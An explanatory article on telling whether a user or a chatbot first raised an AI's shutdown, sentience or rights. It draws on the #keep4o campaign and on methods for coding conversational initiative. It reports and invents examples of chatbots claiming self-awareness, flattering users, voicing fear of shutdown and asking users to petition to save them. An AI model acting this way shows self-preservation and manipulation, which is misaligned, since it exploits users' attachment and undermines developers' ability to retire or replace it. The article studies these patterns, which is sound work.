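# Deciding whether the user or the chatbot first raised shutdown, sentience or AI rights

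## Why ask who first raised an AI's shutdown or rights in a chat?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text, and companies regularly replace old models with new ones. Since 2025, some users have protested when a company retired a model they liked. Others, including the United Foundation of AI Rights, campaign for protections for AI systems themselves. Some campaigners took up the cause after long conversations with a chatbot. Observers disagree about whether the user or the chatbot introduced the cause, or whether it developed gradually as each message went a little further than the last.

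The best-known case concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o. A critic named Terre, whose views were reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, argued that training had left the model prone to flattery and emotional mirroring. Terre took the passion of the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence that the model catered to people so well that it led them to resist its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several generations of GPT models, gives a similar warning and suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment.

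Campaigners reject this account. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent users and calls talk of addiction or delusion a harmful stigma. The campaigners supported their case with a survey of 604 people and a library of more than a thousand testimonials. Neither these reports of benefit nor the campaign's existence, from which Terre inferred influence, shows who first mentioned retirement in any particular chat.

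### The #keep4o campaign

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Willison (2025) recorded the reversal as it happened. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it again, though free users did not get it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any later retirement.

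The protest, named after the hashtag #keep4o, continued after the reversal. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. That angered people who had chosen GPT-4o. It also makes their transcripts harder to interpret, since a different model may have written some of the replies.

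On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company argued that newer models now offered more of both, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The campaigners objected that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o at all. The share of all users is therefore a poor measure of the model's popularity among those who could choose it, and OpenAI did not publish a figure for that group.

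OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on 13 February, but business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). The main petition, "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT", had 21,900 signatures in mid-February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), and 23,930 by October, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The ITHome article dates the petition to April 2025, months before the first removal. Around thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others can run it, instead of giving access through ChatGPT. Software developers can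 still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as their shutdown date.

### Why people signed

One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that paying customers should choose which model they use, and gathered 1,196 signatures. A Reddit user whom Willison quoted relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and found that GPT-5 got in the way of that work. Stated reasons like these don't support reading the more than 20,000 signatures as 20,000 people whom a chatbot had recruited, or as 20,000 believers in AI rights.

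*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) has the largest count of users' reasons. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that made a definite demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% and to keep or restore access in 42%. Only 12% fell under "rights and welfare", a category that combines the rights of humans, users and AI systems, so the share arguing for an AI's own rights is probably lower. These figures are rough because Wu has so far checked the sorting of users' reasons on a sample of 200 posts and has not yet checked the sorting of their demands.

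The same person often has both practical and personal motives. In a comment on *4o*, a Change.org topic page, a writer with a spinal cord injury credits GPT-4o with getting them writing again, calls it by name and describes it as a treasured family member. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, also found both dependence on the model at work and personal attachment in posts from the first days of the protest. A few appeals are based on the model's own standing. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition for open weights, cites Anthropic, a rival company, as having recognised that models have "unique characters".

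People can also be annoyed by a model's retirement for ordinary reasons. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-5.6, the complaints in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) were largely about cybersecurity research and writing quality. So a campaign to save a model does not by itself show that the model argued for its own survival.

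There is some evidence of chatbots making claims about themselves, though. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The reporters found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them, and in such chats it often suggested that it had become self-aware. This is a small share of an unrepresentative sample, but it is enough to take the possibility seriously and to make the order of events in a conversation worth checking.

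### How a chatbot produces a reply

A conversation is a series of turns, each a message from the user or the chatbot. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the underlying model the text of the conversation so far, because the model does not remember earlier turns the way a person would. The model then continues that text.

The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models that OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 accept 1.05 million tokens, about the length of several long novels, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A remark about shutdown in turn 3 can therefore still affect turn 300, whoever made it. If a chat outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense the oldest text, and the chatbot may then continue a theme whose first mention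 is no longer in the window.

Before the first turn, the chatbot usually receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the service, which users normally do not see. In one possible example, the #keep4o campaigners allege in their press release that, after the January announcement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If this is true, a cheerful comment from GPT-4o about its retirement that February was due at least as much to OpenAI's instruction as to anything the user had typed. Saved memories and personas can add more text that does not appear in the transcript.

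Chance also affects what a model says. A model builds its reply one token at a time, through a process called sampling. It scores every candidate for the next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Usually, a token with score s has a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose a reply so far reads "After the update I will be", and the only candidates are "faster" with a score of 2, "different" with 1 and "gone" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts "gone" to under 2%. At a temperature of 1, the same conversation will produce a remark about the model's disappearance roughly one time in eleven, and everything after that remark will build on it.

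A chatbot that rarely brings up its own shutdown may still do so at least once in most very long conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of mentioning shutdown, the chance of at least one mention in 40 replies would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real replies are not independent, since each depends on what came before, so this figure is only illustrative. A user who started the same chat again might get a different first mention, or none, so readers should be careful not to read too much into one transcript.

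### First mention, escalation and causal contribution

People who argue over these transcripts tend to run three questions together.

The first mention of a theme is the earliest turn in the available record in which the theme appears. Once a reader has settled what counts as the theme, finding the first mention mostly takes careful reading, provided the record starts where the conversation did.

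The user or the chatbot escalates the theme of shutdown, sentience or AI rights when one of their turns makes it stronger, more personal or more demanding than before. Finding an escalation means comparing each turn with earlier ones, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether an expression of sympathy, for example, counts as one.

Whose contribution made the difference is a question about cause. Answering it requires knowing what would have happened if one contribution had been missing and the rest had stayed the same. Rereading the transcript can't settle that, because the transcript contains only what did happen.

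An invented four-turn conversation shows how much the answers can differ. In the first turn, a user asks a companion chatbot to tidy up a cover letter and mentions having read that the company will retire this version of the chatbot next month. In the second, the chatbot returns the edited letter and adds a line about being frightened of being switched off. In the third, the user says they are sorry to hear that and asks whether the letter is too long. In the fourth, the chatbot shortens the letter and asks the user to start a petition to save the chatbot.

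The user raised the subject first, in the opening turn. The chatbot then escalated twice, turning a piece of news into a personal fear and the fear into a request. But suppose the company's system prompt tells the chatbot to play a character who dreads being switched off and asks users for help. An investigator generates the second turn 100 times under each of three conditions. With both the user's remark about retirement and the company's instruction in place, 90 replies express the fear. That number falls to 85 without the remark and to 2 without the instruction. In this made-up example, the user's remark hardly mattered, and the decisive contribution to the plea came from the company, which does not appear in the transcript.

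The third answer depends on what the investigator removes. If the instruction had told the chatbot to express fear only when a user brought up retirement, deleting either the instruction or the user's remark would have prevented the plea. Both would have been necessary, so dividing the responsibility into shares that add up to 100% would make no sense.

Terre argues that fewer people would have fought GPT-4o's retirement if the model had been less ingratiating. A screenshot in which the chatbot mentions its own shutdown first would not prove this causal claim, since some of those users might have protested anyway, as users of GPT-5.6 later did. A screenshot in which the user raises it first would not refute the claim either, because the chatbot's replies can turn a mildly curious user into an activist.

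### What depends on the answer

Developers need to know who raised the subject because each answer calls for a different response. If a chatbot brings up its own survival unprompted, the fault probably lies in its training or its system prompt. If users raise the subject and the chatbot escalates it, the developer has to change how the chatbot responds. If users arrive upset and the chatbot answers calmly, the chatbot may need no fix, and the complaint is about how the company handles retiring models. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in response to user feedback and then drew on that feedback in designing later models. A company that uses protest to measure demand has good reason to check whether its own chatbot prompted some of that protest.

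Who raised the topic first can affect whether outsiders take campaigners seriously. A campaigner who read about the retirement in the news, raised it in a chat and got a neutral reply has a good answer to the charge that the chatbot manipulated them, at least in their own case. If they reread the chat and find that the chatbot introduced both the danger and the remedy, they might want to reconsider the argument away from the chatbot.

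The question also matters to legislators, journalists and pollsters who treat petitions as a sign of what the public thinks about AI. Twenty thousand people who reached a view separately are stronger evidence of public feeling than twenty thousand who each heard the same appeal from the same model. Newspapers and hashtags also spread one message to many people, but anyone can look up a newspaper article. Outsiders can't see private chats, so they have no way to notice that the signatures have a common source.

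Who raised a topic first does not settle whether a claim about it is true. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and a chatbot's warning that this would happen would have been correct whether or not the user had asked for it. Who first complained about the fifteen days' notice also has no bearing on whether it was too short. Models learn from human writing, including a great deal of fiction about machines that become conscious, so a chatbot's unprompted claim to have feelings doesn't show that it has them. Such a claim could still be true if the user suggested the idea first.

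## How have researchers coded initiative in conversation?

Decades before ChatGPT, linguists and computer scientists were working out how to tell who is leading a conversation. They studied helpline calls, secret police recordings and a radio show about money. Control over where a conversation goes next, including the introduction of a new theme, is usually called initiative. Their methods for tracking it carry over fairly well to chatbot transcripts, though they designed them for human speakers.

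### Control, turn by turn

In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), Whittaker and Stenton analysed four dialogues and proposed rules for deciding who has control at any moment. They sorted utterances into four types: assertions, which are statements of fact; commands, which are meant to get something done; questions, which are requests for information; and prompts, such as "uh-huh", which add no content.

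| Type | Example | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "The update arrives on Friday." | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command | "Send me the draft." | The speaker |
| Question | "Which update?" | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Prompt | "Okay." | The hearer |

The coding depends more on an utterance's purpose than on its grammar, so "my suggestion would be that you call them" counts as a command. Whittaker and Stenton found that the type of utterance predicted shifts of control and that cue words did not.

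In an invented exchange, a user asks a chatbot, "How long should my soup simmer?" The chatbot replies, "The soup needs an hour, but I am worried about my retirement." The user asks, "When is your retirement?" and the chatbot answers, "Retirement comes in February unless a petition stops the company." The user asks, "Where can I sign it?" The chatbot replies, "No petition exists yet, so you could start the first."

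If an annotator (a person or language model that assigns codes to turns) gives each message a single code, the conversation becomes three questions and three answers, with the user in control throughout. An annotator who codes each clause separately would give the chatbot control twice, once for the worry that nobody asked about and once for the closing suggestion, which works as a command. Because chatbots tend to write long replies, the choice between coding messages and coding clauses can determine who is coded as having control.

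Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied the rules to 1,862 turns from ten calls to a financial advice show, four software support calls, and ten conversations in which an instructor explained how to assemble a plastic water pump, half by telephone and half by keyboard. The experts controlled 60% of turns in the financial calls and 51% in the support calls, while the pump instructors controlled 91%. A chatbot may therefore control nine turns in ten just because it is giving instructions, such as how to cook a dish, so a fair comparison needs conversations of the same kind.

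Walker and Whittaker also looked at how control passed from one speaker to the other. Sometimes the speaker in control gave it up with a prompt, which the researchers called an abdication, or signalled that they had finished by repeating or summarising what they had said. In the remaining shifts, the other speaker interrupted. Abdications and summaries made up about 61% of the shifts in the financial calls and 65% in the support calls.

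Walker and Whittaker tested whether the topic changed when control shifted by checking whether pronouns such as "they" referred to something from before the shift. In the financial calls, 7 of 34 third-person pronouns referred back in this way after an interruption, compared with 4 of 142 after an abdication or summary. The gap was narrower in the support calls, at 17% compared with 10%. They concluded that interruptions usually stay on the topic, often to clear up a problem, and that people often change topic by mutual agreement.

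That makes some first mentions harder to interpret. If the user had answered the soup advice with "okay, thanks" and the chatbot had then brought up its retirement, the user would have made room for a new topic without choosing that one. Walker and Whittaker also note that control and topic can each change without the other. An annotator therefore still has to look for the first mention separately.

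### Who sets the goal

A single record of control also hides the difference between leading the discussion and leading the plan, which matters a lot for campaigns. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) gives the example of a student who wants to take a language-processing course to meet a requirement and asks who teaches it. An adviser who names the teacher leaves the lead with the student. An adviser who says that the student lacks a prerequisite takes over the discussion, and one who also suggests taking distributed programming instead takes over the plan as well.

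Chu-Carroll and Brown distinguish dialogue initiative, which is leading the discussion, from task initiative, which is leading the plan. They coded both in 1,042 turns of dialogue about moving freight by train, in which a manager talked with a partner who played the role of a planning system. The two people split the two kinds of initiative in about 27% of the turns. In nearly all of those turns, the partner led the discussion while the manager still directed the plan.

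In the soup exchange, the words "no petition exists yet" answer the user's question, so the user keeps the lead. The rest of the sentence proposes something for the user to do. Chu-Carroll and Brown assigned task initiative to a speaker if any utterance in the turn directly proposed an action, so their coding would give it to the chatbot here, even though the proposal comes at the end of an answer. A campaigner may correctly remember asking all the questions even if the chatbot supplied the plan.

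For chatbots, an annotator using their scheme should also record who introduced a new goal, as well as who proposed steps towards it. The freight planners had an agreed kind of job to do, and task initiative meant proposing how to do it, but the soup conversation began with dinner and ended with a campaign. A user who writes "I want to keep you online. Any suggestions?" has supplied the goal. Chu-Carroll and Brown treat "Any suggestions?" as an explicit request for the other party to take both kinds of initiative, and a chatbot that proposes a petition in reply has done what the user asked.

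Annotators found task initiative hard to agree on. Three of them coded about a tenth of the freight dialogues, and Chu-Carroll and Brown measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, researchers want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.67 and 0.8. The annotators reached 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative.

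Part of the trouble was that the manager's partner held task initiative in only 4% of turns. Two annotators who each applied a label to a random 4% of turns would agree on about 92% of them by chance. If they agreed on 97%, kappa would still be only about 0.6. Anyone coding a large set of ordinary chats for a chatbot's pleas to survive will probably have the same problem.

### Who introduces the words

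Coding by hand is slow, so Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2020), in *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, automated some of it. They ran their method, ConversationShape, on more than 97,000 dialogues. It uses four measures, which they calculate separately for each speaker and divide by the number of utterances in the whole conversation:

- Question is the number of questions the speaker asks.
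- Information is the number of recurring words, meaning words that appear more than once in the conversation, that the speaker was the first to use.
- Repetition is the number of words that the speaker picks up from the other party, plus words such as "it" and "that" which point back to something earlier.
- Flow is repetition minus information. A negative score means that the speaker mostly brings in new material, and a positive score means that the speaker mostly follows up.

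Vakulenko and colleagues compare the two speakers on the first three measures by calculating (A − S) / (A + S), where A is the assistant's score and S is the score of the person seeking information. The result runs from −1, when only the seeker scores, to +1, when only the assistant does.

Apart from common words such as "the", three words recur in the six messages about soup. The user introduced "soup", and the chatbot repeated it. The chatbot introduced "retirement" and "petition", and the user repeated "retirement" but referred to the petition as "it".

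| Measure | User | Chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Information | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/6 = 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Repetition | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Flow | +0.17 | −0.17 | |

The user asked every question, but the chatbot introduced two of the three recurring words, and the user then adopted both. Someone who counted only questions would conclude that the user was leading. Three recurring words are too few for the exact values to mean much, but in a conversation of several hundred turns the same calculation could show which speaker's words came to dominate.

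The measures give "soup" as much weight as "retirement", so a researcher interested in AI rights would have to restrict the count to relevant words. They also depend on exact vocabulary. If the chatbot had said "retirement" and the user had replied "so they're shutting you down?", the program would not have connected the two. Vakulenko and colleagues call their repetition measure crude and recommend inspecting individual dialogues more closely.

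Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2021) conducted a larger study of more than 150,000 transcripts in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search*. They dropped flow and replaced the question measure with direction, which also counts requests and statements of need. Direction is more useful here because "please help me stay online" isn't a question. They also added volume, the number of characters each speaker writes. Volume is less useful here, since a chatbot may write far more than its user whatever the subject.

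### Topic analysis in criminal trials

Lawyers have a similar problem when an informant wears a hidden microphone, because the defence may argue that the informant brought up the crime. For such recordings, the American linguist Roger Shuy lists who introduced each topic and how the other person responded. His paper *Evidence of Cooperation in Conversation Topic-Type in a Solicitation to Murder Case* gives the count for one case under a fictitious name. In the first recording, the government's agent introduced 27 topics, including every topic that bore on the defendant's guilt, and the defendant introduced 5.

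How people respond to a topic matters because they feel obliged to say something about whatever comes up. *Can Linguistic Evidence Build a Defense Theory in a Criminal Case?* (Shuy, 1981) describes this as a conventional rule of conversation. A reply to a topic is therefore not in itself agreement.

Shuy recounts his first case of this kind, the trial of Texas businessman T. Cullen Davis, in Language Log's *Texas v. Davis*. An employee, David McCrory, told police that Davis had asked him to find someone to kill Davis's estranged wife, the judge in their divorce and two witnesses. The FBI fitted McCrory with a microphone, and he recorded four conversations. The first trial ended with a hung jury, and a second began in Fort Worth in 1979.

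Shuy found that McCrory had introduced every topic about killing, usually in vague terms such as "doing" the judge. Davis tended to respond with silence, a cough or a change of subject. The exception was a passage that newspapers had already printed, in which McCrory said he had got the judge "dead for you" and Davis appeared to answer "Good".

The FBI had also filmed that meeting from a van. The video showed that Davis had left the car to fetch sunglasses from the boot and was calling out to McCrory about another subject, what to tell McCrory's boss about his absences from work, while McCrory, still in the car, talked about murder in an ordinary voice. Shuy set out each man's words in a separate column and asked the jurors to read one column at a time. Davis's "good" and "alright" then looked like parts of his own sentences about the boss. The jury acquitted him. Shuy thinks the analysis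 persuaded them, though they had heard more than a month of other evidence.

Two people typing in turn can't talk over each other in this way, but a user who writes "okay, good" under a long reply may be answering only one part of it. The list of responses also shows whether the user took up a topic after it was first mentioned. In the soup exchange, the user responded to the chatbot's worry by asking a question and to the petition by offering to sign. If the user had written "anyway, can I add carrots?" instead, the first mention would have been the same, but the user would have declined to follow it up.

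Topic analysis can't show who raised a subject before the recording began, which is a weakness in a case like Davis's. McCrory raised the crime on tape, but that is an informant's job, and he said that Davis had asked for the killings before anyone was recording. A user may likewise have raised the chatbot's retirement in an earlier chat that nobody kept.

Courts have had other objections. Tiersma and Solan (2002), in *The Linguist on the Witness Stand*, reviewed published American opinions and found that nearly every appeals court to consider the matter had let trial judges exclude this kind of testimony, although other judges had admitted it in unpublished cases. Some judges thought its reliability was unproven, particularly when experts seemed to claim to know what a speaker intended. Others thought jurors could understand an ordinary conversation without help. The Faculty Lounge's *Linguistics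 Experts in Court* (2018) makes a similar complaint about Shuy replaying and slowing down tapes, which lawyers have always done.

Tiersma and Solan defend a narrower role for the linguist, who points out who raised which topics and leaves the jury to decide what the speakers meant. The same limit seems sensible for chatbot transcripts. An annotator can show that a chatbot introduced a petition in turn 4 without claiming to know why the user offered to sign it.

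### When one speaker tends to agree and elaborate

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them and offer something extra. This undermines assumptions that work reasonably well for conversations between two humans.

Walker and Whittaker assumed that listeners interrupt when they notice a problem, so they treated a lack of interruption as a sign of shared belief. But a chatbot that doesn't challenge a user's claim about the chatbot's consciousness may be agreeable rather than share the belief. Human speakers also give up control by saying "okay" and nothing more, which a chatbot seldom does. If the user writes "okay", the chatbot will usually produce another paragraph, and an annotator applying the control rules will credit it with the lead. The annotator could easily mistake this habit of writing at length for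 an attempt to steer the conversation.

Chu-Carroll and Brown built a program to predict who would hold the initiative next. In the freight dialogues, it missed 13 of the 31 cases in which dialogue initiative shifted after a factual question, partly because the person answering had volunteered helpful information. Chatbots routinely volunteer information, so annotators could compare what a chatbot adds when discussing shutdown with what it adds on other subjects, such as soup. If it always suggests a next step, then suggesting one about its own future is not unusual.

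Vakulenko and colleagues treat repetition as a sign that a speaker endorses the importance of a word. They also found that models tuned for responsiveness repeated too much, and labelled them "parrots". A chatbot's repetition of "sentience" is therefore weak evidence that it is promoting the idea. Counting words can also make a paraphrase look like a new topic. If a user mentions retirement and the chatbot elaborates on "deletion", the chatbot appears to have introduced a topic, although it has mostly reworded the user's.

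Shuy's list of responses has the same limitation. Davis's coughs and changes of subject were informative because a willing partner in crime could have responded differently. A chatbot might respond just as warmly to a user who looks forward to its replacement as to one who wants to save it. An investigator would need to see how the chatbot answers the first user before treating its warmth toward the second as a sign that it was advocating for itself.

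## How can shutdown, sentience and rights themes be coded turn by turn?

To find out who first raised an AI's shutdown, an annotator has to decide whether each turn contains the theme, how it was introduced and how far the turn develops it. There is no standard scheme for this. The one below combines parts that researchers built for other purposes, and nobody has tested the combination on real transcripts.

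The coding scheme takes the format of its definitions from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which uses 28 codes to describe conversations that users found harmful. Its method for recording how a theme arose comes from research on police interviews with children, and its strength scale comes from a manual for rating counselling sessions.

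### What counts as each theme

Each theme needs a definition, an example that fits, a near miss and an exclusion. All the examples here are invented.

| Theme | Counts | Near miss | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown: the AI stops running, or someone erases it | "What happens to you when they switch you off?" | "I'm logging off now, good night." (Only the user is leaving.) | "How do I shut down a Linux server?" |
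| Deprecation: a company retires or replaces a model | "They are retiring you in March." | "Is there a newer version of you?" (Nothing is going away.) | "Why does Python call this function deprecated?" |
| Sentience: the AI has, or lacks, feelings or awareness | "I feel lonely between your messages." | "I understand your question." (This is a figure of speech.) | A lonely robot in a short story that the user asked for |
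| Rescue or rights: someone should save or protect the AI, or owes it something | "Someone should stop them deleting you." | "Can I save this chat before March?" (The user wants the text.) | A news article about robot rights that the user pastes in for a summary |

One turn can contain several themes. "Someone should stop them deleting you" belongs under both shutdown and rescue. Sentience and rights also need separate codes, because a person can believe that a chatbot has feelings without wanting to campaign for its rights. Moore and colleagues' personhood code can't separate the two, since it covers both "You feel emotions" and "You deserve respect like a human".

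Moore and colleagues exclude fiction and text meant for someone else, such as a poem that the chatbot drafts for the user to send to a friend. Annotators should do the same but keep a list of the excluded turns, because one person in the study began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

### Coding a claim without judging it

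Moore and colleagues label a chatbot's claim to have feelings "bot-misrepresents-sentience" and a user's belief in those feelings "user-misconstrues-sentience". They classify both as delusional content. The names imply that the claims are false. Some advocates of AI welfare dispute this, and they would have reason to distrust a count of first mentions that used these labels.

However, most of the judgement is in the codes' names. The codebook's instruction is to look for messages in which "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient", and another team could keep that instruction but rename the code "chatbot claims AI sentience". The study's code for delusional thinking would be harder to make neutral, because annotators must decide whether an idea is extremely implausible.

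An annotator codes a theme by recording who wrote the turn, which AI it concerns and what it asserts, without judging whether the assertion is true. Some assertions, such as a retirement date, are easy to check, but the result goes in a separate column and doesn't change the code.

Denials also count as mentions. A chatbot that writes "as an AI, I have no feelings and no fear of being switched off" in the middle of a chat about tax has brought up sentience and shutdown. A codebook that covers only claims of sentience would miss this turn. The annotator codes it as a mention and adds a minus sign to mark the denial.

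### How the theme arose

In *"And Then He Hit Me." Disclosure Patterns in Forensic Interviews*, Røed, Baugerud and colleagues (2025) studied 131 Norwegian police interviews with children aged three to six, all of whom reported abuse. They found where each child first reported it and classified the interviewer's last question before that point. About half of these questions asked for a specific detail, such as where someone was. Another 28% were suggestive, meaning they pressed for a certain answer or introduced something the child hadn't mentioned, and 14% offered a choice, usually between yes and no. Only one was a fully open invitation to talk.

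The same approach works for chatbots, except that either party may be the one asking. Each turn that contains a theme gets one of five codes:

- Unprompted: the other party's last turn neither contained the theme nor asked about it. A chatbot finishes an invoice and adds that the company is retiring it in March.
- Invited: the other party asked an open question. The user asks, "What's on your mind?" and the chatbot answers, "My retirement."
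- Led: the other party's question took the answer for granted. The user asks, "Why does being deleted scare you?" and the chatbot explains why.
- Echoed: the turn repeats the other party's point and adds nothing. The user writes that the company is retiring the chatbot, and the chatbot agrees that it is.
- Extended: the turn takes up the other party's point and adds a feeling, a reason or a demand. The chatbot agrees that the company is retiring it and complains that nobody asked its opinion.

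Counselling researchers already distinguish simple reflections, which repeat what someone has said, from complex reflections, which add meaning. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* (2018), a trial of a programme for young people, gives "some of you are ready to make changes" as an example of a simple reflection. A complex reflection might add that the listeners hope the changes will improve their lives.

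Yes/no questions such as "Are you afraid of being deleted?" are hard to code because they suggest an answer, but the chatbot can still say no. Røed and colleagues grouped them with suggestive questions as leading, and a chatbot's tendency to agree is a reason to do the same. Moore and colleagues don't separate leading questions from open ones, so "Why do you feel angry?" and "Do you feel angry?" get the same code. A workable compromise is to code the reply as invited, tag it "yes/no" and report the results both ways. With or without the tag, the first mention belongs to whoever asked, because the question named the theme.

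### How far it goes

Each of these turns also gets a level from 1 to 3:

1. Mention: the turn brings up the theme as news, a question or a possibility.
2. Claim: the turn asserts, or takes for granted, that the AI feels something, stands to lose something or deserves something.
3. Action: the turn asks for action, proposes it or promises it.

A turn escalates the conversation if it exceeds the highest level reached so far in any of the four themes. In the earlier cover letter example, the user's news is level 1, the chatbot's expression of fear is level 2 and its request for a petition is level 3.

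The idea of rating strength comes from *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008). Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that aims to get clients to talk themselves into changing, and one version of the code had raters score the strength of clients' statements from −5 to +5. The first version had combined clients' wishes, reasons and commitments, and the total failed to predict who would change. Later research found that only commitments predicted change directly, while wishes and reasons predicted later commitments. This is a good reason to code claims separately from requests and promises, though nobody knows whether typing "I'll sign" to a chatbot predicts much about what the person will do.

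A three-level scale is much coarser than an eleven-level one. A chatbot that asks for a signature and later begs for one scores 3 both times, so researchers who want to study repeated pleading will need a finer scale.

As with control, an annotator should code a long reply in parts. Miller and colleagues divide speech into complete thoughts, and the turn can take the code of its strongest thought on each theme. The annotator must also keep the codes in order. The first version of their coding scheme only counted behaviours over a whole session, and they recommend a sequential version for studying how one person's words affect the other's.

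An overall impression of who led the conversation is a poor substitute for coding each turn. In the trial of the youth programme, raters disagreed so much on all five whole-session ratings that the researchers dropped them and relied on counts of specific behaviours instead.

### Hard cases

A chatbot may write "I won't always be here" long before anyone writes "shutdown". The annotator marks such a remark as a hint, gives it no level and reports the first mention twice, once counting hints and once excluding them. They should mark hints without reading ahead, because almost any wistful remark looks like a lead-up to someone who has already seen a later, explicit mention. Moore and colleagues' codebook also separates vague language from claims of sentience. It gives a chatbot's description of itself as "the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself" as an example that doesn't count as such a claim,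 and has a different code for mystical themes.

The annotator doesn't count role-play as long as both parties treat the character as a character. Counting starts when one of them applies the theme to the actual AI, as in "I don't mean the robot in the story, I mean you." The annotator codes that turn as the first mention and also notes who proposed the story. The shift can be hard to identify, and Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision trying to get their language-model annotator to distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

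If a user pastes in text from another chatbot, the annotator records both who sent it and who wrote it, because the user introduced the theme to this conversation in another chatbot's words. One user in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several new conversations. Anyone who read only one of those conversations would conclude that the user had raised the theme first.

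Sometimes a theme takes two turns to appear. For example, a chatbot writes, "March will be hard for me," and the user replies, "Because they're retiring you?" The annotator assigns the first mention to the turn that makes the theme explicit, here the user's, but marks it as joint and records both turn numbers because the chatbot's message invited the guess.

Coders have to record some first mentions as "origin undetermined". The record may start partway through, or its earliest mention may refer to something missing, as in "like you said last night". Røed and colleagues also had incomplete transcripts, about 70% of which began only with the second phase of the interview.

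Even an export that looks complete can mislead coders about who raised a theme first. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or regenerates a reply, and Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch of each conversation to analyse. A theme may have first appeared in a reply that the user discarded. The user had probably read that reply, although the chatbot's later replies would not build on it.

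### A worked example

In this invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot for help with a vegetable garden.

| Turn | Speaker | Message | Theme | How it arose | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | "Help me plan a vegetable bed for spring." | None | | |
| 2 | Chatbot | "Start with peas. I may not be around for the harvest, but the plan will keep." | Hint | Unprompted | |
| 3 | User | "Why, are they replacing you?" | Deprecation | Unprompted | 1 |
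| 4 | Chatbot | "Yes, the company retires this version in March." | Deprecation | Invited (yes/no) | 1 |
| 5 | User | "Oh no. How scared are you?" | Sentience | Unprompted | 2 |
| 6 | Chatbot | "Very. Retired models get switched off." | Sentience; shutdown | Led; unprompted | 2; 1 |
| 7 | User | "How far apart do the peas go?" | None | | |
| 8 | Chatbot | "Five centimetres. Would you sign a petition to save me?" | Rescue | Unprompted | 3 |
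| 9 | User | "My other chatbot wrote, 'Every AI deserves a say in its future.'" | Rights | Extended (pasted) | 2 |
| 10 | Chatbot | "Yes, every AI deserves a say." | Rights | Echoed | 2 |

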